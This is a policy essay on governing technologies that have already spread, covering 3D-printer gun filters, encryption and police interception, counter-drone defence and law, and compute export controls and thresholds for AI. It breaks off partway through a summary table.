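Removing the filter may be easier than building it. Weinberg points out that desktop printers descend from open-source designs and that their owners expect to modify them, so one software update could remove the check. Bruce Schneier, the cryptographer whose textbook featured in the disputes over exporting code, makes a similar point in *3D Printer Surveillance* (2026), where he compares the filters to software that tries to stop general-purpose computers from copying films.

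Supporters often cite colour copiers and office printers, many of which refuse to reproduce banknotes. Weinberg attributes any success of this approach to a concentrated industry whose products are hard to modify. Central banks also design the notes and print patterns on them that machines can recognise. Gun regulators lack this advantage because nobody can require gun designers to include such a mark.

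The strongest argument for the laws is that inconvenience can deter some people even if determined people can get around it. Farrar notes in *Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* that laws have changed behaviour before by removing the easy choice. A teenager who downloads a popular design and tries to print it on a family printer might give up if the print is blocked. Alvin Bragg, the Manhattan district attorney, told ABC7 New York that the law "could be a complete game changer". Bill Decker of the Association of 3D Printing, which supports both states' laws, told Lieb that "it's not going to work", because criminals would alter their designs or print elsewhere.

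Like the removal of gun designs from popular websites, a filter would probably stop some casual users and few committed ones, and even that would take years. Decker estimates that the world already has more than 3 million printers, and the laws do not require owners to replace them. Farrar expects manufacturers to add filters to printers for every market if both New York and California require them, much as software companies in the 1990s often shipped one version of their encryption worldwide. But printers also come as kits, and hobbyists build them from ordinary motors and electronics. New York's definition covers a "machine capable of rendering a three-dimensional object", so its courts may have to decide when a box of parts counts as the finished product, as the Supreme Court did with gun kits.

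## Defending against technology that has already spread

A filter in new 3D printers would do nothing about the millions of printers that people already own. Encryption software and small drones have spread at least as widely. Governments can still limit what someone achieves by misusing such a technology, and raise the odds of catching that person. To do so, they have to:

1. Decide what to protect and which misuse matters most.
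2. Notice the misuse in time.
3. Stop it at a cost they can pay repeatedly.
4. Limit the damage when an attempt succeeds.
5. Identify and punish those responsible.
6. Change the method when offenders adapt.

A defence is failing if more attempts succeed or if stopping each one costs more. Failure can also be hard to see, because offenders may have moved to a method that nobody is counting.

### How police adapted to encryption

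While the dispute over encryption was still going on, American police secured access to telephone calls through the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994. The Act requires telephone carriers to build their networks so that, on a court order, they can isolate one customer's calls and deliver them to the police with the numbers dialled. Congress authorised $500 million to help carriers convert older equipment. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extended the duty to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network.

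The Act has little effect on encrypted messages. A carrier has to decrypt a message only if it supplied the encryption and can undo it, and most messaging apps are exempt from the Act. A carrier can therefore give the police a complete copy of a message that they cannot read.

Built-in access also attracted spies, as critics of key escrow had warned stored keys would. In late 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into several telephone companies and copied information that police had requested under court orders. Officials then advised Americans worried about their calls and texts to use encrypted apps.

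Encryption usually hides what people say but not who contacts whom, when, or from where. Traffic analysis, the study of these patterns, can reveal the members of a group without anyone reading a message, but it requires records on many innocent people. The NSA collected American telephone records in bulk until Congress ended the programme in 2015. A federal oversight board had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. Targeted requests for one suspect's records are far more common in police work, and investigators rarely dispute their value.

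European courts have restricted general retention of communications data since 2014, when the EU's highest court struck down a directive that required it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) summarises a non-binding opinion on a Belgian law by Maciej Szpunar, one of the court's advocates general. He would allow general retention if companies kept the categories of data strictly separate, so that nobody could combine them into a picture of a person's life. The Belgian law does not require this, and he advised the court to reject several of its provisions.

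### Breaking into criminal phone networks

EncroChat sold encrypted phones for about €1,000 and charged €1,500 for every six months of service. The phones could delete messages automatically and erase everything when the owner entered a special PIN. French gendarmes kept finding them during operations against organised crime, according to *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023) by Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors. The gendarmes opened an investigation in 2017 and discovered that the company's servers were in France. In April 2020 they began using malicious software to copy users' messages.

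By June 2023 police around the world had arrested 6,558 people in the EncroChat investigation, and courts had imposed prison sentences totalling 7,134 years. Authorities had seized 103.5 tonnes of cocaine and seized or frozen almost €900 million. EncroChat had about 60,000 users, so police made roughly one arrest for every nine users, although some of those arrested may not have owned an EncroChat phone.

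Police read messages sent over EncroChat, an encrypted phone service, without having to break the encryption. According to *EncroChat*, a legal history by Lannier (2026), France's Court of Cassation found that investigators had decrypted nothing because they had collected the messages in readable form. Investigators used similar methods against a rival service, Sky ECC. The FBI secretly ran its own encrypted phone company, Anom, in an operation that led to more than 800 arrests in 2021.

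Most of the legal challenges concern secrecy. France classified its technical methods as a defence secret, so defendants could not check whether the data were complete or unaltered. The French Constitutional Council accepted this in 2022, partly because judges can ask for secret material to be declassified. Lannier objects that the law sets no limits on the use of secret methods and that defendants see only the transcripts investigators select.

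Defendants outside France have also struggled to challenge evidence gathered by French police, because courts in their own countries generally trust the police to have followed the law, while French courts may refuse to hear people whom France is not prosecuting. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights dismissed a complaint by two EncroChat defendants in Britain because they had not first used remedies in France. Lannier doubts that a foreigner could easily have found those remedies or that French courts would have accepted the claim.

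Some courts have excluded evidence taken from encrypted phones. *The European offensive against encrypted phone evidence* (Computer Weekly, 2026), by Yehudi Moszkowicz, a lawyer who defends people in these cases, describes several examples. A court in Imperia, Italy, rejected the whole EncroChat dataset because nobody could verify it. The high court in Zurich rejected Sky ECC messages because police had taken keys from phones in Switzerland without Swiss consent. A court in Valencia acquitted 14 defendants in a cocaine case after excluding the same kind of evidence.

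The EU's highest court may soon settle who must hear these challenges. Crimesite's *Advocaat-generaal EU-hof* (2026), a Dutch report from 5 December, describes an opinion by another advocate general, Andrea Biondi. He argues that France must let foreign defendants contest the Sky ECC interception on the same terms as defendants in France. He does not think courts must automatically exclude the evidence in the meantime, and he does not say the operation was illegal.

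These operations worked because criminals had gathered on a few expensive services. French judges accepted the EncroChat operation as sufficiently targeted because it was limited to that service's users. The same reasoning would hardly justify copying the messages of everyone on WhatsApp or Signal, which are free and have mostly law-abiding users. Criminals who move to those apps are safer from mass infiltration, though police can still hack or seize an individual suspect's phone.

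### Whether police lost their evidence

American courts publish an annual count of wiretaps that encountered encryption, excluding foreign-intelligence surveillance. The earlier totals in the table come from the Mercatus Center (2016), a free-market research group, and the later ones from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*.

| Period | Wiretaps authorised | Wiretaps that met encryption | Wiretaps police could not decipher |
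|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2014 | 32,539 | 147 (0.45%) | 15 |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 (30%) | 486 |

Prosecutors filed no details on 329 of the 2025 wiretaps. If the encryption count covers only the other 1,406, the share was about 37 per cent.

For years, official predictions about encryption looked wrong. The Intercept (2016) reported that the number of state wiretaps that encountered encryption fell from 22 in 2014 to seven in 2015, while officials were warning that encryption increasingly obstructed them. One reason is that few people used encryption. In 2000, Diffie and Landau described the encrypted share of the world's communications as "still minuscule". That changed when popular apps began encrypting by default, as WhatsApp did for all its users in April 2016.

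The total number of wiretaps fell by 58 per cent between 2015 and 2025. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts attributes part of the latest drop to the Drug Enforcement Administration, which had cleared a backlog in 2024, but that does not explain the decline over the whole decade. Police may also see less reason to pay for a wiretap, which costs $92,963 on average, if they expect the messages to be unreadable. In that case the statistics understate how much access police have lost, because they omit wiretaps that police never requested.

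Besides wiretaps, police use location records, online backups and seized phones as evidence. In 2016 the FBI dropped a court case against Apple after an outside company opened a dead gunman's iPhone. Arrests from wiretaps rose by 3 per cent in 2025, to 5,633, although a single Florida circuit accounted for 869 of them. Officials were right that live interception would lose much of its value, but their warnings came about twenty years early. No comparable statistics show whether police have less evidence overall.

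### Layers of defence against drones

Defenders usually combine several methods against drones because each one misses something:

- Detection relies on radar, radio receivers, cameras and microphones. Radar can confuse a small drone with a bird, and a receiver cannot hear a drone that sends no signal.
- Jamming blocks the pilot's radio link or the drone's satellite navigation. It doesn't work on drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, and it can disrupt other people's equipment.
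- Interceptors include missiles, guns, nets and other drones.
- Physical protection, such as netting, window grilles or concrete walls around transformers, limits the damage from drones that get through.

Airports can detect drones but have few safe ways of stopping them, since jamming may interfere with aircraft and a falling drone can hurt someone. They often suspend flights instead. In December 2018, reported drone sightings disrupted London's Gatwick airport for more than a day and affected about 140,000 passengers. Police never identified a culprit, and easyJet alone estimated its losses at £15 million.

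Smugglers use drones to fly drugs, phones and weapons to prison cell windows. The British government counted 1,712 drone incidents at prisons in England and Wales in the year to March 2025, 43 per cent more than the year before. Prisons are easier to defend than most places because they are few and do not move. Better windows and netting can stop a delivery even if nobody notices the drone.

Ukraine has the most experience defending against drones. Soldiers near the front carry detectors and jammers and hang nets over roads. Against Shahed-type drones aimed at cities and power stations, the country uses electronic warfare, machine guns on pickup trucks, helicopters, fighter jets and small interceptor drones. Reuters' *Inside Ukraine's drive to defeat the dreaded Shahed drone* (2026) followed one interceptor crew. After a Shahed appears on radar, the crew has a few minutes to fly its drone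 close enough to see the Shahed on camera, then hit it and detonate. One night the crew launched ten interceptors without finding a target, and it abandoned another mission because of fog.

By April 2026 Ukraine's interceptor drones were bringing down 40 per cent of Russia's long-range attack drones, up from about 25 per cent in winter, according to an air force commander. On some nights electronic warfare disabled nearly half of the drones launched. Ukrainian air force data for March show that more than 1,000 of about 6,500 drones got through. Reuters could not verify the figures. Russia also launches decoys, so an interception does not always save a target.

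### What it costs to stop a drone

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has estimated that a Shahed drone costs Russia about $35,000. The table compares that with the price of one shot from three defensive weapons. The price of the Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, comes from Just Security, and the price of the missile used in NASAMS, a medium-range air defence system, comes from CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*.

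| Weapon | Price per shot | Price compared with one Shahed |
|---|---|---|
| Sting interceptor drone | $2,500 | 1/14 |
| AIM-9X missile fired from NASAMS | slightly over $1 million | 29 times |
| PAC-3 MSE, the newest Patriot missile | $4 million | 114 times |

Interceptors often miss. If Ukraine needs five $2,500 Stings for each Shahed, it spends $12,500 to destroy a $35,000 drone. If it needs 14, the two sides spend the same. These figures leave out crews, radars and vehicles, which probably add a good deal to Ukraine's costs. The commander of a crew that Reuters followed thought that even 50 interceptors would be worth using on one Shahed. Those would cost $125,000, more than three times the price of the Shahed but far less than the cost of a damaged power station.

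Peter Mitchell, a US Army officer, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that defenders should compare an interceptor's cost with the loss it prevents, so a $4 million missile is cheap if it saves a $2.5 billion destroyer. This holds for a single shot, but in a long war a missile fired at a drone is also unavailable for the next attack. Lockheed Martin made about 600 PAC-3 missiles in 2025, Just Security reports, and Ukraine used about 700 in four winter months. In April 2026 Ukraine stopped 89 per cent of drones but only 17 per cent of ballistic missiles. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, links the low rate for ballistic missiles to a shortage of interceptors after heavy use in the Iran war. Mitchell wants cheaper weapons to use against drones so that armies can keep the expensive ones for ballistic missiles.

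Defence also raises the attacker's costs. If a defence stops a share r of drones, the attacker must launch 1/(1 − r) drones for each one that gets through. At 90 per cent, that is ten drones, or $350,000, which happens to match the CSIS estimate of Russia's cost per target struck. At 95 per cent, the goal Ukraine's defence minister set in February, that is 20 drones, or $700,000. An improvement from 50 to 55 per cent would raise the cost by only about $8,000. The last few percentage points are worth much more to the defender than the first ones, although they are usually the hardest to achieve.

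### Who may disable a drone

The United States allows few people to stop a drone by force. Federal agents in the Justice and Homeland Security departments have had this power since 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions*, but local police did not receive it then. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2026) explains that tracking a drone through its control signal could violate the Wiretap Act, and shooting it down could violate the ban on destroying aircraft in flight. A separate law forbids deliberate interference with licensed radio communications.

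The SAFER SKIES Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, gave state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies similar powers against credible drone threats. Federal rules followed on 1 July 2026, during the football World Cup. Authorities had recorded more than 600 drone incursions into restricted airspace around American venues by 20 June, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026).

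*CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes two levels of certification for countering drones. The first lets officers detect, track and confiscate drones and warn their operators. An agency needs a second certificate, obtained through an FBI training centre, to jam, seize control of or destroy a drone. Agencies may use only technologies on a federal list and must report what they do. The powers expire at the end of 2031.

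The FCC's *Supporting State, Local, and Tribal Efforts to Counter Drone Threats* sets out the changes to radio rules that made jamming possible. The commission gave agencies permission to use radio frequencies nationwide for 180 days, which ends around the end of December 2026 unless the commission extends it. It also ruled that officers acting under the Act would not be liable for jamming.

CTIA, the mobile phone industry's trade association, objected in August. It argued that the FCC could not exempt local police from the ban on interference because Congress had not done so. It also asked for a monitored pilot programme and clear duties to avoid disrupting phone networks. Mobile customers could lose service if police jam carelessly, but police may have only minutes to act, and requiring each network's approval first could make the power useless in an emergency.

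The Act gives no such power to private companies or individuals. The operator of a stadium or power plant who sees a threatening drone still has to call a certified agency, so the Act helps only if an agency is nearby and already equipped.

### When defence is enough

Ukraine's cheap interceptors show how quickly a favourable cost ratio can disappear. The first model to destroy a Shahed, in early 2025, became ineffective after four months because Russia increased the drone's speed from 170 to more than 200 km/h. Ukraine built faster interceptors and produced 100,000 in 2025, according to its security council (Air Force Times, 2026). *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Ukraine was gaining the upper hand by spring 2026, but Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July, and the gap between drones launched and drones shot down widened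 again.

A defence is adequate only if its users can replace it about as fast as attackers change their weapons. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that in the last full week of November, Ukraine shot down 77 per cent of the jet drones and neutralised 91 per cent of the others. About 255 jet drones and 70 others got through. These figures imply that jets made up around 60 per cent of the drones launched and nearly 80 per cent of those that got through. Each interception costs between $2,000 and $4 million, according to *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save* (Mukhina, 2026).

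The number of targets matters because an attacker can pick the least protected one. Suppose, for illustration, that equipment to detect and jam drones costs $500,000 per site. Covering 500 airports would cost $250 million, while covering 100,000 schools would cost $50 billion. Jammers and interceptors are therefore practical for prisons, airports and large events, but too expensive to install everywhere. Some defences, such as software patches, cost almost nothing to copy.

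Finally, a defender has to be able to survive its failures. If each attempt has a 99 per cent chance of being stopped, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 per cent.

Ukraine has survived more than 1,000 drones getting through its defences in a month because each carries a limited amount of conventional explosive, although together they have deprived millions of people of heating and light. Police can likewise tolerate some unreadable messages, as they tolerate some unsolved crimes, because each does limited harm. A nuclear attack would still be a disaster if defences stopped 99 per cent of the weapons. Where a single successful attack would be catastrophic, governments cannot rely on interception alone and also need to control the supply or deter the attacker.

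### Punishment, norms and who pays

Punishment works on people the authorities can identify and reach. A drone pilot who enters restricted American airspace risks a penalty of up to $100,000, confiscation or federal charges, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). These penalties probably deter hobbyists, especially now that Remote ID can link a drone to its owner. They would matter less to a smuggler flying an unregistered drone at night. The pilot at Gatwick, if there was one, was never identified or punished.

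States are harder to punish. The laws of war prohibit attacks on civilians. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian officials and commanders over earlier strikes on Ukraine's power grid, but the strikes continued. The warrants make it harder for those men to travel, and a shared rule gives other governments a reason to impose sanctions or supply air defences. But such rules restrain governments mainly when they expect to lose something by breaking them.

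Defence often shifts the cost from the people who make or misuse a technology to its possible victims. Drone manufacturers do not pay for netting at prisons, and airlines bore much of the cost of Gatwick's closure. US taxpayers will cover part of the cost of defence against drones through $500 million in federal funds across 2026 and 2027, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *2026 Safer Skies Act Paves the Way for Drone Defense*. At the illustrative price of $500,000 per site, that would equip 1,000 sites. Ukraine pays for its defence with its own budget, foreign aid and private donations, some of which charities spend directly on interceptors.

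## Whether computing power is still a chokepoint for AI

Governments that want to control the supply of AI, as well as defend against its misuse, usually focus on computing power. Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled staff, but people can copy data and algorithms as easily as an encryption program, while chips have to be made in a factory.

### The case in 2024

Sastry and colleagues published the fullest case for treating compute as a chokepoint in February 2024, and it fits the five questions well. Compute was necessary, because developers trained every leading general-purpose model on thousands of specialised chips. It was fairly hard to substitute, although better algorithms could partly make up for fewer chips. Few companies supplied it. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company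 ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Authorities could detect large clusters of chips by their size and power consumption, and sellers could withhold chips from particular buyers.

Outsiders can find a large data centre in satellite images, but they can estimate its computing power only within a factor of about four, which is far less precise than nuclear accounting. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a site in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, calculated how much heat the units could remary, and used that to estimate the power available for computers. They then used sales figures to estimate which chips were inside. Water vapour above a cooling tower and blurred fan blades suggested that the buildings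 were in use. They put the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on the H100, a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Their 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000.

Sastry and colleagues also listed weaknesses in their case. Algorithms and chips keep improving, so a given capability needs less compute over time. Some narrow models, for example in biology, could be dangerous even though they need little compute. Controls also give buyers a reason to smuggle chips or build a separate supply chain.

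### Export controls and compute thresholds

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but its policy has changed repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that also covered the weights of some AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the administration then relaxed controls on some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, and put a 25 per cent tariff on them, while Congress worked on bills to tighten the controls.

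In November 2026 the US government tightened its rules on chip exports. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the new rule adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials think buyers there may pass the chips on. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights.

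The rule's largest change concerns rented compute. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau said the aim was to align protections on remote access with those on chip shipments (BIS, 2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

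"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, less than a thousandth of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a model's developer has legal duties. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 imposes transparency and incident-reporting duties on developers who use more than 10^26. A US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 also used 10^26 for general models, but set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences because of worry about narrow models.

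Legislators like these thresholds because developers can estimate a model's compute before training it, but nobody can test its capabilities until afterwards. Compute is only a proxy for capability, though. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, its leading model in 2025, with about 6.6 × 10^25 operations, below California's threshold.

### Falling compute for a given capability

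Compute thresholds become less useful as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard had been falling about threefold a year. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) still uses that figure.

Suppose a capability takes 10^26 operations today. After t years it takes 10^26 ÷ 3^t, which falls below 10^24 when

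3^t > 100, so t > log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

The answer depends heavily on the rate. Ho and colleagues' range corresponds to a fall of about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years from 10^26 to 10^25 | Years from 10^26 to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 5.3-fold | 1.4 | 2.8 |

The central estimate may be too low for current models, because it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and developers now get much of their improvement from later stages. Rahman estimates that computation per dollar also grows 1.37-fold a year as chips get cheaper. Combined with the central estimate, this means the cost of a capability falls about 4.1-fold a year, or 100-fold in roughly 3.3 years.

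Falling costs do not necessarily help small developers catch up. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz's summary of a paper they wrote with Nicholas Brown, distinguishes two effects of greater efficiency. The "access effect" lets more people afford a given capability. The "performance effect" lets anyone with a given budget build a better model, and whoever has the largest budget still gets the best one.

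Suppose a leading company has 100 times as much compute as a small one, and both benefit from the same threefold yearly gain. After 4.2 years the small company can match the leader's original model. The leader has had the same gains, so it is still ahead by a factor of 100, or by more if it has also bought more chips. Dangerous capabilities should therefore appear first at a few large companies and spread later, whether or not those companies share their models.

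The paper's model assumes that everyone has the same access to new algorithms, but leading companies keep some of theirs secret, which would increase their lead. However, performance on many tasks has a ceiling. If an older model is good enough to help somebody make a weapon, a better one elsewhere doesn't make it less dangerous. Heim and Pilz hope that leaders will use their better models for defence, but they warn that this may not work in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence. Their prediction of gradual spread also fails if a large developer gives its model away.

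### The gap between open and closed models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without paying for the original training, so limits on training compute don't affect its users. Governments need to know how far the best open-weight models are behind the best closed ones, which companies offer only as a service.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models on an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

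These figures grow each day until somebody releases a better open model, so the lag at release is a fairer comparison. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo. The five lags average 107 days and show no clear trend. As Raschka notes, companies may reach these scores earlier with unreleased models, so the lag behind the true frontier is probably longer.

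Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a similar lag for open models, about 4.4 months, by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete. It also finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in less than a year. This extrapolation is risky because it relies on few models, and it comes from an organisation that campaigns for open software.

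The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where it arguably matters more. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared closed models with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the result in *The Epoch Brief* in October, before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has broadly held since. On three of AISI's simulated networks, Kimi did about as well as a closed model Anthropic released in June. Neither completed the hardest network.

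Epoch AI researchers gave GLM-5.3, a model several months behind the leading models, access to security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Working alone in an isolated test system, the model produced attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not get the same result against Chrome.

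### How Chinese developers keep up with fewer chips

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, which has much less compute than the United States. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, which is probably one of China's largest.

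Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with a fourteenth of the leader's compute would be about a year behind, and one with half would be about 93 days behind. This rough calculation assumes that companies use their data centres in similar ways and that test scores track effective compute, and neither is quite true. Even so, Chinese developers are closer to the frontier than their hardware would suggest.

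Chatham House attributes this to the ingenuity of developers who improve their algorithms when they are short of chips. Its example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that produced strong models for far less money than its American competitors. This is good evidence that algorithms can partly replace chips. But DeepSeek-R1 was about four months behind on Raschka's measure, and Chatham House accepts that export controls have limited Chinese companies' compute.

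Another explanation is that Chinese developers learned from American models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, which can be much cheaper than learning the same skills from raw data. The stronger model's owner can refuse to serve a customer but can't take back answers it has already sent. According to *AI*, a technology analyst's commentary (Parekh, 2026), Chinese companies relied on three American resources: smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models. The US government and the leading American AI companies moved against all three in November 2026.

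Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of the restrictions. If they do, it would suggest that they owed much of their progress to American technology. But the restrictions came at almost the same time, so it will be hard to tell which mattered most.

China's own chips are unlikely to fill the gap soon. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output, and that its newest chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. On these estimates, Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia.

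Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030. Its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and Somala and Bye doubt that China will produce its own before 2030. Huawei is trying to compensate by connecting thousands of weaker chips into one system, though communication between distant chips is slower. It also plans to stack circuits, but Nvidia will probably do so two years earlier. These are forecasts, and Huawei has already brought some of its plans forward.

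### Smuggled and rented chips

On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers containing his company's chips were being smuggled. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also said Nvidia had complied with export controls. He did not say how many chips were involved. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, a wide range that reflects how uncertain the scale of smuggling is.

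Nuclear inspectors can compare what enters a plant with what leaves it, but nobody keeps similar accounts for chips once a buyer has them. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI compute at 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. Even if authorities could account for 99 per cent of it, 157,000 H100-equivalents would be unaccounted for, nearly twice the capacity of Horinger.

Renting may have been more important to China than smuggling. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report, cites *South China Morning Post* figures that China remotely uses about one million H100-equivalents of foreign compute in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If Huawei's newest chip is about half as fast as an H100, as Somala and Bye estimate, the 1.5 million chips Huawei makes in 2026 would equal about 750,000 H100s, less than China rented abroad that year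 on these figures.

The forecast for 2027 predates the November rule. Rented chips are easier to control than smuggled ones because they stay in a known building and their operator can cut off a customer. But the operator needs to know who the customer really is, and the rule depends on what exporters know about how their chips will be used.

### Training across many small sites

Authorities can spot large data centres, so compute governance relies on developers continuing to train in them. Some developers have instead trained models on computers at many separate sites connected through the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest such projects had used about 1,000 times less compute than the leading models. They had been growing about 20-fold a year, while the frontier grew fivefold. At those rates the gap would shrink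 fourfold a year and close in

log 1,000 ÷ log 4 ≈ 5 years.

Epoch AI itself gives five and a half.

Decentralised projects would need a huge amount of hardware to keep growing at that rate, and most of their members are small companies and volunteers. The largest volunteer computing project was Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, it could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, roughly as many as developers used to train the leading models of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI thinks decentralised projects are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, but that they still limit what governments can regulate if enforcement depends on large data centres.

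Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI development, used a simulation based on published experiments to examine whether a well-funded developer could avoid regulation through distributed training. Rahman concluded that the developer could exceed every existing compute threshold this way, although it would waste much of the computation. The results are an extrapolation, because the largest real distributed training experiment used roughly a hundredth of the compute in the scenarios that matter most. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures very uncertain above 10^26 operations.

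Rahman recommends that governments combine several rules:

- Owners would register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, or with more than 1,280 GB of the fast memory attached to AI chips, which is the amount 16 H100s have.
- A registry would record who owns each chip and when it changes hands, with a way to verify its location.
- People who report illegal training would receive legal protection and a share of any fine.
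- Inspectors could visit suspected sites at short notice, as American and Russian inspectors did under their nuclear arms treaty.

The Senate has already passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports. Rahman also recommends tracing large purchases through financial records but rejects limits on internet speed because they would burden everyone else.

The registration limit of 16 H100s would be far lower than the threshold in the 2023 executive order, which required reports only on clusters with the computing power of about 100,000 H100s. Very few organisations had clusters that large. Sixteen H100s cost around $400,000, so many universities and medium-sized companies would have to register, though ordinary research workstations would fall below the limit. In effect, governments would rely on paperwork and informants instead of satellites, much as they do for guns.

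A chip registry would have a major advantage over gun registration because most AI chips are new, while most guns in circulation are old. Bogaart and colleagues report that the compute added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, chips sold in the latest year make up 60 per cent (1 − 1/2.5) of all the compute ever sold, and those sold in the latest two years make up 84 per cent. A rule that applied only to new chips could therefore cover most of the world's compute within two years. The share covered would rise more slowly if sales growth slowed.

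### Computation when a model runs

Training thresholds do not count the computation a model uses after its release, called inference. As Rahman notes, developers can to some extent get a similar improvement by training a model with more compute or by letting it use more compute on each task. A model below a training threshold may therefore perform like one above it if it uses enough inference.

This weakens thresholds, but it makes chips more valuable to whoever runs the model. Suppose one H100 can run ten copies of a model at once. A single hacker needs only part of a chip, but an organisation that wants a million copies working around the clock needs 100,000 chips, more than the estimated capacity of Horinger. If each copy also has to compute ten times as long to match a better model, the organisation needs ten times as many chips to do the same work.

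Chip speed is a poor measure of inference capacity. Bogaart and colleagues report that newer chips can improve inference much more than they improve raw speed, and Epoch AI has built a separate index to measure inference. The November export rule uses total processing performance, which is based on speed, so a limit in those units could allow much more inference on some chips than on others.

### Three answers to the five questions

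Whether compute is still a chokepoint depends on what somebody wants to do with it.

| Question | Training a frontier model | Obtaining a capability a year old | Running models at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary? | Yes | Not for training, if somebody has published the weights | Yes |
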